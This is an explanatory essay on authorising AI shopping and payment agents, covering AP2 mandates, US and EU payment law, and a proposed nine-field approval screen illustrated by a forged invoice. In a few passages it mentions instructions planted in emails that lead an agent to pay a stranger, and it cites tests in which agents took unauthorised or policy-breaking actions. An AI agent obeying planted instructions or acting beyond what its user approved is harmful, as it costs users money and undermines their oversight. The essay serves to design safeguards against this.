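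AP2 would help her if the shop used it. The shop would have to obtain a checkout mandate before completing the order, and the agent couldn't produce one that she had approved. If the shop charged her anyway, it would have no evidence of her consent. But a shop that accepts saved cards without a mandate can complete the order as Instacart did, and in that case the lack of a mandate doesn't prove that she hadn't consented.

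The article's headline, that Google's records are "no help" with an unapproved purchase, overstates the article's argument. Luitel accepts that AP2 can show the limits a user approved and what each company saw. He objects that it doesn't set rules for who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. AP2's specification leaves the same matters out of scope, although it states that automatic retrieval would be of "substantial utility".

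Retrieval matters because the card issuer, which usually handles the complaint, receives the payment mandate but not the list of items. EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for shops, issuers and card networks to look up what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July, would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require those records to be linked across companies.

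Even complete records may not help when an agent makes a bad decision. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes an agent given $5,000 to arrange a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman concludes that authorising an agent to spend money does not authorise it to make judgements for the user.

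According to AP2's documentation, the limits still cap the loss when a model chooses badly. That is only a partial reply, because $5,000 is still at risk here. A more useful reply is that much of what Wagman calls judgment can be written down. Software can check flight dates, refund terms and baggage, and it can check "near the beach" once the user gives a distance. Wagman wants mandates to include such conditions, for example "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Written statements of scope made a large difference to the coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested, but those statements were complete, and few families would think to rule out a counteroffer that leaves out their baggage.

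The user could also approve each booking, and might then spot a mistake such as the wrong weekend before paying. Wagman expects companies to abandon this safeguard and thinks they should, because an agent that asks every time is only "a faster checkout button". But an agent that compares 40 hotels and asks about one still saves its user time. The user might also miss the wrong date, as volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment missed many unsafe requests. Her signature would then prove that she approved the booking, even though she hadn't noticed the date.

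PayPal, which supports AP2, argues that responsibility stays with the user, the merchant or the issuer, and that signed records will make disputes predictable and fair. But nobody disputes the facts in the holiday example. PayPal also leaves out the agent's provider, which may have been best placed to prevent the mistake. Wagman suggests deciding in advance who pays, for instance by asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Under that test, the provider would probably pay for the wrong weekend, since its software could have compared two dates at almost no cost. The user might pay for the hotel if she never mentioned the beach.

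When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Wagman also wants a duty of loyalty, because a provider that earns fees or advertising money from shops has a reason to favour them that its users can't see.

### US law on contracts and mistakes

Wagman writes that no rule currently divides such losses among the user, the provider, the merchant and the payment company. But some US law does apply between the user and the merchant or bank, and much of it is unfavourable to the user.

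The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or read the terms. Under the official comments, such a program is a tool and its user is responsible for the results, so on the ordinary reading Fowler had probably bought the eggs. According to the same comments, courts may need to reconsider this treatment if programs become able to act autonomously.

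UETA also lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose a shopper types 10 instead of 1 on a shop's website, and the site gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She can cancel the effect of the mistake if she promptly tells the shop, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

But the right covers an error a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Fowler made no error on Instacart's site, because his own agent placed the order. A shop could also argue that its review page gave a chance to correct the mistake, even though only the agent saw the page. Where this provision doesn't apply, UETA leaves the matter to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake, so the user's remedy is much less certain.

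Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. This definition excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if a relative or co-worker who has permission to make transfers exceeds that permission.

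Software isn't a "person" under the regulation, so the comparison isn't exact. A court could treat the agent as the consumer's tool, which would make the transfer her own, or treat the provider as the person she gave access to. Under either reading, the bank is unlikely to refund her when the agent simply buys the wrong thing.

| What happened | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent orders the wrong item with a debit card the user connected | Authorised, so she has no refund right for an unauthorised transfer |
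| A thief steals the card details from the agent's provider and spends the money | Unauthorised |
| The agent pays after the user has told her bank to stop accepting its payments | Unauthorised, if she gets no benefit |
| A stranger's planted instructions make the agent send him money | Unsettled |

In the last case, the user can argue that the stranger started the transfer and that she never gave him access. The bank can answer that the payment came from an agent she had connected. A lot of money may depend on which of them is right. If a consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, her liability is at most $50. Waiting longer can raise it to $500, and if she doesn't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the statement that shows them, she may have no protection for later ones.

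Credit cards come under a separate law, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use doesn't count as unauthorised if the cardholder made it look as though the person using the card had permission, which is called apparent authority. Fowler had given Operator his logins and received the eggs, so he would have had a weak case for calling the purchase unauthorised. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that a shop failed to deliver as agreed, but the shop delivered what Operator ordered.

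Companies can change who bears the loss by contract. A shop's terms might treat any order from a connected agent as the customer's own, leaving her to rely on the returns policy. A card issuer might promise to refund an agent's mistakes, but it would need to know what she had asked for, which a payment token or a list of charges doesn't show. The wrong pair of shoes could cost one customer $199 and another nothing, depending on the card and the shop.

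### When €48.00 becomes €51.20

EU law puts more weight on what the customer saw when she approved the payment. For many online payments, banks must use strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of evidence, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both, so that a change to either makes the code invalid.

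Suppose Marta approves a €48.00 grocery order that her agent has prepared. The shop then replaces an out-of-stock cheese with a more expensive one, and the total becomes €51.20. *Dynamic linking*, from the European Banking Authority (EBA), covers this kind of case. If the exact price was known in advance, the shop has to charge the amount she agreed to. If it wasn't, as with goods that the shop still has to weigh, her bank must either authenticate her again for €51.20 or decline the payment, even though the increase is only €3.20. If the total had fallen to €46.50, her original approval would have been enough.

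The European Banking Federation, which put the question to the EBA, had argued that the rule covered only changes made during authentication, and that a second check was unnecessary if the customer had agreed that the total might vary and the increase was within her reasonable expectations. It also pointed out that a shop may pick the groceries at 4 am, when she isn't there to approve a change. This is a real practical problem, but her expectations are harder to establish when an agent has accepted the substitutions for her.

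Asking the user to approve a maximum amount solves most of this problem, for example "€48.00 now, and up to €55.00 if the shop replaces or weighs items". A recital that the EBA quotes requires the authentication to be specific to the maximum amount the payer has agreed to, so the €51.20 would go through if the bank authenticated her for €55.00. The approval screen should show both figures, because a user who sees only the estimate hasn't agreed to the maximum.

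Dynamic linking applies only when the bank uses strong authentication. Banks may skip strong authentication for some payments, including many online payments up to €30 and others they assess as low-risk, so those payments have no code to invalidate. The rule also allows one approval for a batch of payments, tied to the total and the named payees. Marta could approve three bills at once, and her agent couldn't add a fourth payee without asking again.

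Purchases approved in advance fit these rules less well. Shops can take some payments, such as subscription charges, without the customer present because the shop initiates them under an earlier agreement. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that under the planned EU regulation an agent can't use this route for a purchase the customer requested. The customer would need a standing agreement with the shop itself.

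The agent's AP2 signature therefore doesn't remove the bank's duty to authenticate the customer. For the shoes, a bank could perhaps authenticate her in advance for a purchase of up to $200 at one named shop. An open mandate that lists five shops has no single payee to show her, so the agent would probably have to bring her back to authenticate before it paid, unless the bank could skip strong authentication for another reason.

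### The new EU regulation and Marta's invoice

The Payment Services Regulation, which Berryman discusses, isn't yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political deal in November 2025, announced in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council formally adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still has to approve the text at second reading, and the chair of its economic committee has said she would recommend accepting it unamended. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), a summary of the late-November session, mentions no vote on the text. The regulation will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, so not before mid-2028. Until then, the current directive and Article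 5 remain in force.

The new rules will make payment companies liable in more cases. According to the law firm Linklaters, a transaction that a fraudster initiates or changes will count as unauthorised, and the payment company will have to cover the loss. This rule might help a user whose agent paid a stranger because of planted instructions, if a court decides that the stranger initiated the payment. It would help less if the user herself approved a forged invoice.

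Before Marta approves the €480 transfer, her bank has to make her aware of the amount and payee, and dynamic linking stops anyone from changing them after she approves. But if the account number on Friday's invoice is already the forger's, the code from her approval is valid for a payment to the wrong person. AP2 wouldn't help either, because the electrician sent an ordinary email, not a signed order.

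How the bank identifies the payee therefore matters. EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* explains that Article 5 doesn't prescribe a method, though an account number is one possibility. A screen that showed only the electrician's name, copied from the invoice, would leave out the account number, which was the only wrong detail. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before a euro transfer and warn the customer if they don't match. Her agent can't see who owns the account, so she should read any warning from the bank herself before she sends the money.

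## Three pending approvals written out in full

Marta spent the rest of Monday with a client and opens her agent's list of requests at noon on Tuesday. Two of the three have changed in the meantime. On Monday afternoon an email arrived in the electrician's name, replacing Friday's €480 invoice with one for €640 and giving new bank details. One of her colleagues has also filled the hour that the agent had proposed for the meeting. A minimal approval screen would show her this:

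- Allow this action? Send payment, €640.00.
- Allow this action? Update event, "Budget review".
- Allow this action? Delete account.

She could approve all three in five seconds. If she did, she might send €640 to a forger, and she would lose a gift-card balance she doesn't know she has in her old shop account.

The fuller requests below are a proposal, not a copy of any product's screen. Each has nine fields, some supported by much better evidence than others.

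### What Marta has lost after a day away

People lose their place in a task quickly. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) had 96 students play a planning game about supplying tanks and interrupted them about every two minutes with a radar task that lasted 30 to 45 seconds. After each interruption, the students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first click, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between clicks. Altmann and Trafton think the memory of a goal fades while a person attends to something else, so the person needs a cue to bring it back. When students had an eight-second warning before each interruption, those who could still see the game during the warning restarted faster than those who saw a blank screen. Seeing the game made no difference when the warning lasted two or four seconds.

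These delays were short and followed short breaks. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis) found that longer and more demanding interruptions slowed people down more, but it tested nothing longer than a minute. The experiments suggest that Marta will need reminding, but they don't show how much she has forgotten. Evidence from ordinary work also suggests she will need reminding. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) cites a study of 10,000 recorded programming sessions in which programmers rarely resumed editing within a minute and usually looked for the context of their task first.

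The students came back to the game as they had left it, but Marta's errands have changed while she was away. She needs a reminder of what she asked for and an account of what has happened since. In *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption*, people solving simple puzzles found it harder to resume when the visual cues had changed after the break. A field headed "Changed since Monday" can at least show her which details she remembers are out of date.

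Hapuarachchi and Edwards build workspaces for people who leave coding agents running, and they plan to test whether a fixed place on the screen helps users pick up the work again. To pass, returning users will have to say what the work was for, describe what has changed and choose a sensible next instruction. Hapuarachchi and Edwards have no results yet, but these three tasks are also a good standard for an approval request. Marta should be able to do all three without opening her inbox. In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly want users who return to a background agent to understand the current situation and see what they can do next.

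### The invoice

| Field | What Marta sees |
|---|---|
| Result | €640 goes to a bank account that appears on none of the electrician's earlier invoices. |
| Exact action | One transfer of €640.00 from your current account to Brandt Elektro, account ending 9026 (with the full number written out). |
| Your instruction | "Pay the electrician's invoice from Friday, €480." Monday, 9:05. |
| Why you need to approve | Your rule covers every payment. The amount and the account also differ from the invoice you asked the agent to pay. |
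| Changed since Monday | An email at 15:20 on Monday replaced the €480 invoice. The sender explains the higher price as "extra cabling" and gives no reason for the new account. |
| What you can't undo | Once your bank sends the money, you normally need the recipient's consent to get it back. |
| Deadline | 18 December, according to Friday's invoice. The sender of the new email wants the money by tomorrow. |
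| If you don't answer | No money moves. You get a reminder on 16 December, and the request expires at the end of the 18th. |
| Choices | Call the electrician first, on the number from last year's invoice. Edit the amount or account. Don't pay. Pay €640 to the new account. |

The result comes first because "Send payment" names only the operation, and Marta would have to work out its effect herself. The exact action shown must match what the software will send to the bank, including the full account number, because a forger can copy the electrician's name.

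Her own words are the best cue to what she wanted on Monday. They also include the €480 figure, which reveals the problem. A paraphrase such as "You asked for the electrician to be paid" would hide the problem by leaving out the amount.

She can judge from the reason for asking how much attention the request deserves. People in Yan's experiment approved most of the overreach that their own rules sent to them for approval, so a routine reason shouldn't distract her from an unusual one. Here the second sentence matters far more than the first. A weekly cap of €600 would have blocked this payment, but only by luck, since the forger could have asked for €590.

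The deadline needs a source because anyone can invent a deadline. With both dates in view, Marta can see that the urgency comes only from the new email. She can also see, from the field on what happens if she doesn't reply, that nothing will happen if she takes an hour to check.

The choices include a phone call because she can't confirm by reading alone that the new account is genuine. The phone number has to come from an old invoice, because a forger would put his own in the email. "Edit" lets her correct a detail without refusing the whole job and explaining why in a chat. If she does refuse, the agent should ask whether she objects to this account or to paying at all. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), Amazon Web Services' guidance for designers of such screens, also warns against preselecting the approve button for a risky action, because someone could confirm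 it by pressing Enter accidentally.

### The meeting

| Field | What Marta sees |
|---|---|
| Result | The budget review moves from this Thursday to Wednesday of next week, and three people get a notice. |
| Exact action | Move one event from 10 December, 11:00, to 16 December, 14:00. Notify Ines, Pavel and Sofia. No other event changes. |
| Your instruction | "Move Thursday's meeting to next week." Monday, 9:05. |
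| Why you need to approve | Other people will see the change. |
| Changed since Monday | Monday's request proposed Tuesday 15 December at 10:00. Pavel is no longer free then. |
| What you can't undo | You can move the meeting back, but the notices stay in three inboxes and someone may fill the free hour on Thursday. |
| Deadline | Tomorrow at 18:00, so that everyone knows the evening before. |
| If you don't answer | The meeting stays on Thursday at 11:00, and the agent withdraws this request. |
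| Choices | Move it. Pick another time when all four are free. Keep Thursday. |

The agent worked out this deadline itself from the time of the meeting, and the request gives the reason so that Marta can disagree. If she knows that her colleagues check their calendars at breakfast, she may be happy to decide later.

Agents can't be relied on to handle such dates by themselves. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, 2026), users returned to a conversation after a long gap. The agents checked the clock and noted that a scheduled date had passed, but many still told the user to prepare for the event. Giving them the computed relation between the current date and the scheduled one eliminated the error. Ordinary software should therefore work out whether the meeting is in two days or already over, and tell both the agent and Marta.

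Editing is more useful here than for the payment. Marta may have a private reason to avoid Wednesday afternoons, and a short list of free times lets her choose another one in seconds. A plain "Deny" wouldn't show whether she disliked the day or wanted to keep the meeting at its original time.

### The old account

| Field | What Marta sees |
|---|---|
| Result | Your shop account closes, and you lose a gift-card balance of €35. |
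| Exact action | Submit the shop's closure form for the account under your private email address. |
| Your instruction | "Close my account there. I haven't used it for years." Monday, 9:05. |
| Why you need to approve | Closing an account deletes data. Your instruction also doesn't mention the balance. |
| Changed since Monday | Nothing. The software last checked today at 12:10. |
| What you can't undo | You can reopen the account for 14 days. After that the shop erases the balance, your order history and your receipts. |
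| Deadline | None. |
| If you don't answer | The account stays open. You get one reminder next week, and the request expires after 30 days. |
| Choices | Close it and lose the €35. Spend the balance first. Save the receipts first. Keep the account. |

Two of these fields are nearly empty, but they should stay. If the request left out the deadline, Marta couldn't tell whether there was none or the agent had failed to find it. "Nothing" under "Changed since Monday" is more convincing with the time of the last check beside it.

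Cloudscape Design System recommends an extra step, such as typing a phrase to enable the approve button, for actions that can't be undone. Marta probably doesn't need one because she has 14 days to change her mind. If the shop erased everything immediately, the few seconds of typing would be worthwhile.

"Spend the balance first" authorises the agent only to look for something she might want and to come back with another request before buying it.

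### From creation to record

The agent shouldn't write these requests itself, because it may have misread an email or followed instructions planted in one. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the job to separate software. This software records what the user has permitted, which facts it has checked with the airline or shop, and what follows from those permissions and facts. It also tracks which entries depend on which others.

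Suppose a traveller has set a limit of $100 for a flight that costs $80. If the fare rises to $120, the software marks the planned payment as out of date, recalculates it and asks her to approve the $20 above her limit. Her permission for another passenger's ticket stays valid because nothing it depends on has changed. She can raise her own limit, but she can't approve anything the airline's rules forbid, so the software blocks those actions without asking her.

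Marta's meeting request could go through the following steps in a system of this kind.

1. Creation: the agent proposes 16 December at 14:00. The software reads the four calendars, writes the request and gives it a number and an expiry time.
2. Display: when Marta opens the request, the software checks the calendars again so that she doesn't spend time on an outdated proposal.
3. Answer: she chooses "Move it". The software stores her approval together with the event, the time and the guests she saw.
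4. Re-check: immediately before acting, it confirms that the meeting still exists, all four people are still free and she hasn't withdrawn her approval.
5. Execution: it marks the approval as used, then changes the event and sends the notices.
6. Record: it keeps the request as she saw it, her answer, the time and the calendar service's reply.

If Marta doesn't answer by Wednesday at 18:00, the request expires and its buttons stop working. Cloudscape Design System advises stating what didn't happen, so the message here would be "This request expired. The meeting is still on Thursday at 11:00." The expired request stays in her history so she doesn't later wonder whether she approved it.

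Replacement works differently because the job is still open. When Pavel's Tuesday filled up, the software closed Monday's request, labelled it "replaced" and linked it to the new one. An old notification on Marta's laptop should open the new request and no longer offer the Tuesday slot. Her edits also create a replacement. If she picks Friday, the software checks Friday and shows her the complete new action before she approves it. A failed re-check in step 4 sends the request back to step 1 in the same way.

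Wang and colleagues' software shows the user the exact action and its material consequences, such as a charge or refund, and accepts only the single word "CONFIRM" as approval. It treats any other reply as ordinary conversation. If an airline requires a reason for cancelling a flight, the user's answer supplies that detail but doesn't authorise the cancellation.

Each confirmation permits one execution, and the software marks it as used before sending the action. This order matters most for payments. If the bank's reply gets lost, the agent can't retry and risk paying twice. It has to find out whether the first payment went through, and it needs a new approval for another attempt. Pavel could still accept another appointment in the short time between the last check and the calendar change. Only the calendar service can prevent that conflict, by rejecting a change based on outdated information.

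Their rule about changed facts may be too strict when the stakes are low. An approval covers only one version of the facts, so if a fare rises and then returns to its old level, the user may have to approve the same price again. That caution is reasonable for a payment, but asking Marta to approve a meeting again when the time and guests are the same would mostly waste her attention.

### How well the separate software worked

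Wang and colleagues tested their system on 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks. Three models took turns as the agent, and another model played the customer. Two AI reviewers judged whether each change the agents made followed company policy and had adequate authorisation, and a person settled their disagreements.

| Outcome, out of 492 runs | Agent alone | With the authorisation software |
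|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one unsafe action | 75 | 8 |
| Tasks completed | 366 | 379 |

The best of three rival safeguards left 41 runs with an unsafe action. Judging by the difference of 13 completed tasks, the improvement didn't come from refusing to act, but with one attempt per task that difference could be luck.

Wang and colleagues tested a variation relevant to Marta's gift card, in which the system did not ask for separate approval of an action's consequences. For example, a customer who pays for a $348 flight with a $500 certificate that gives no change loses $152. The full system requires her to approve that loss as well as the booking. Without the separate approval, the number of airline runs with an unsafe action rose from 6 to 18 out of 150.

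They also constructed 936 cases to test what happens when permissions or facts change after an approval. Software that reused the old approval without checking for changes acted unsafely in 702 cases, while the full system never did. When it could ask for up to four missing items, the full system reached the right outcome in 91.7% of cases. Software that discarded all earlier approvals and started again did so in 25.0%, because it ran out of questions. The researchers built almost all the cases around a change, so the 702 figure doesn't measure how often approvals become outdated in ordinary use.

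A bigger limitation is that no human answered any of these requests. A real customer might type "CONFIRM" without reading, and the software would treat that as valid approval. Developers also have to write down the rules and consequences of every tool correctly. If they had left out the rule that closing a shop account forfeits the gift card, Marta's request wouldn't mention it.

### Which fields have experimental support

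| Field | Support | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Result in one sentence | Tested with people, but uncertain | The consequence screen of Hossain and colleagues did better than a log, though possibly by chance |
| Exact action | Tested with people in small groups | Volunteers in the same experiment approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the details |
| User's own instruction | Tested only together with a log of events | The same experiment, and indirectly the work on memory cues by Altmann and Trafton |
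| Why approval is needed | None | A design judgement |
| What has changed | Indirect | Changed cues made it harder to resume puzzles |
| What the user can't undo | Indirect | Simulated customers in the tests by Wang and colleagues, and interviews with programmers |
| Deadline | Indirect | Tests of agents by Su, not of people |
| What happens without an answer | None | Design guidance |
| Choices, including editing | None | Interviews with programmers who found refusals too blunt |

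No experiment has tested the nine fields together, and nine may be too many. Volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen took about 33 seconds to decide, so three full requests might take Marta a couple of minutes. That is reasonable once a day but not 20 times a day. On a phone, a routine request could show the result, the exact action and the choices, with the other fields one tap away. Any field with unusual content, such as the new bank account, should stay visible.

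A useful experiment would have people give an agent several errands, come back the next day and decide on its approval requests, with different fields removed from them. Some requests should contain mistakes, including false statements in the fields.

### Reaching someone who is away

A finished request still has to reach Marta, and her answer has to get back to the software without the agent being able to alter it. Three technical proposals each cover part of this.

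*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) keeps the agent's model out of the confirmation. In its example, an agent asks an airline to book a flight. The airline returns three web addresses without booking the flight yet. The first takes the user to a confirmation server, where she logs in. That server uses the second address to fetch the flight, date and price, which the airline has signed. If she accepts, the server adds its own signature and sends the result back to the airline, which makes the booking. The agent keeps checking the third address to learn what happened.

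The agent can't change what the user reads. A bank could also collect the account number on its own page, so the agent never receives it. But a page written by Marta's bank couldn't show her that the electrician's earlier invoices listed another account, because those invoices are in her inbox. She needs information from both the agent product, which has the invoice history, and the bank, which has the exact details of the transfer.

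CHEQ was an individual proposal, not a standard, and it left details such as the signature format undecided. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which hosts such drafts, lists the CHEQ draft by Rosenberg and colleagues as expired and archived since 22 April 2026. Work on recording approvals is also unfinished. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft from July, proposes a form of evidence that a named person authorised an action.

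The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool request information from the user through the agent's app. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two methods. The app can show a form, which the user can review and edit before sending. For passwords or payment details, it has to send her to a separate web page instead. The user can accept, decline or cancel, and closing the window without choosing counts as cancelling. The tool therefore doesn't have to treat a closed window as a refusal and can repeat the request later.

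Model Context Protocol (MCP) also suits long waits. The tool can return its question with a note of where the work stood, and the app sends that note back with the answer, so nothing has to stay connected overnight. The app is responsible for notifying Marta. These rules belong to the revision of 28 July 2026, which developers are still adopting. In the beta of MCP's TypeScript toolkit, they have to turn the new revision on. Agent Client Protocol, a related standard, has based its own user questions on the same revision.

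The third method, *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), contacts people on another device. In one example, a customer at a shop's terminal approves a payment on her own phone. The shop's system sends a request to the company that manages her login, which contacts her phone, checks her identity and asks for her decision. Both devices can show the same short code so that she knows which purchase she is approving. The shop's system uses a request number to collect the result, after which the number stops working.

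CIBA has been a final specification since September 2021, so it is the most settled of the three. But its users expect an answer within minutes. The request in the specification's example expires after 120 seconds. *PingOne Platform APIs*, Ping Identity's documentation for one commercial version, gives a default of 120 seconds, a maximum of 300, and a message limit of eight characters. "New bank account" would not fit, and the request would have expired long before Marta left her client.

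One workable arrangement would combine these methods. The agent product stores the full requests and sends Marta one notification: "Three decisions waiting. First deadline: tomorrow, 18:00." The notification leaves out names and amounts because other people might read them on her locked phone. Marta then answers on a form like MCP's. If she approves a payment, a short CIBA request or her bank's own app checks her identity, and the bank shows her the amount and payee again, as EU rules generally require.

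### What to answer first and what to group

The list should put the meeting first, the invoice second and the account last, because the account has no deadline. Moving the meeting is useful only if everyone hears about the change in time. The invoice has the highest stakes, but its only credible deadline is ten days away. If the product sorted requests by whatever deadline an email contained, a forger could put his own request at the top. When two genuine deadlines fall on the same day, the request with more at stake should come first.

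The invoice still needs a visible label, "Bank details changed", because Marta has to phone the electrician and may want to do so during working hours.

Grouping the requests can spare her interruptions, but Jin and colleagues point out that it can also delay an urgent decision. One notification for all three requests avoids this if it shows the earliest deadline. An "Approve all" button would be a mistake because it would let her decide in five seconds, as she could have from the bare list. When an agent needs several permissions at once, Cloudscape Design System shows them one at a time and lets the user skip any of them.

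The system by Wang and colleagues groups related actions in a fixed list with some shared details, such as bookings for two passengers on the same flight. A new flight date applies to both bookings, but approval of one passenger's seat doesn't cover the other's. The user has to agree to the list and may still have to approve a separate consequence of one of its actions.

The calendar change and its three notices fit that description, since all four depend on the same new time and none makes sense alone. Marta could also safely approve three ordinary bills together if each went to an account she had paid before, or approve closing several old accounts together if they held no money and no receipts she wanted. She should be able to remove one item without losing the rest. If one bill changes after she approves the group, only that bill should need a new approval.

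Marta's three pending requests shouldn't be grouped, because they share no details and approving the meeting quickly could lead her to approve the payment just as quickly. She moves the meeting first, then calls the electrician, who has sent only one invoice. She changes the payment amount to €480 and the account number to the one on Friday's invoice, and the software writes a new request for her to approve. She leaves the gift card for the weekend.
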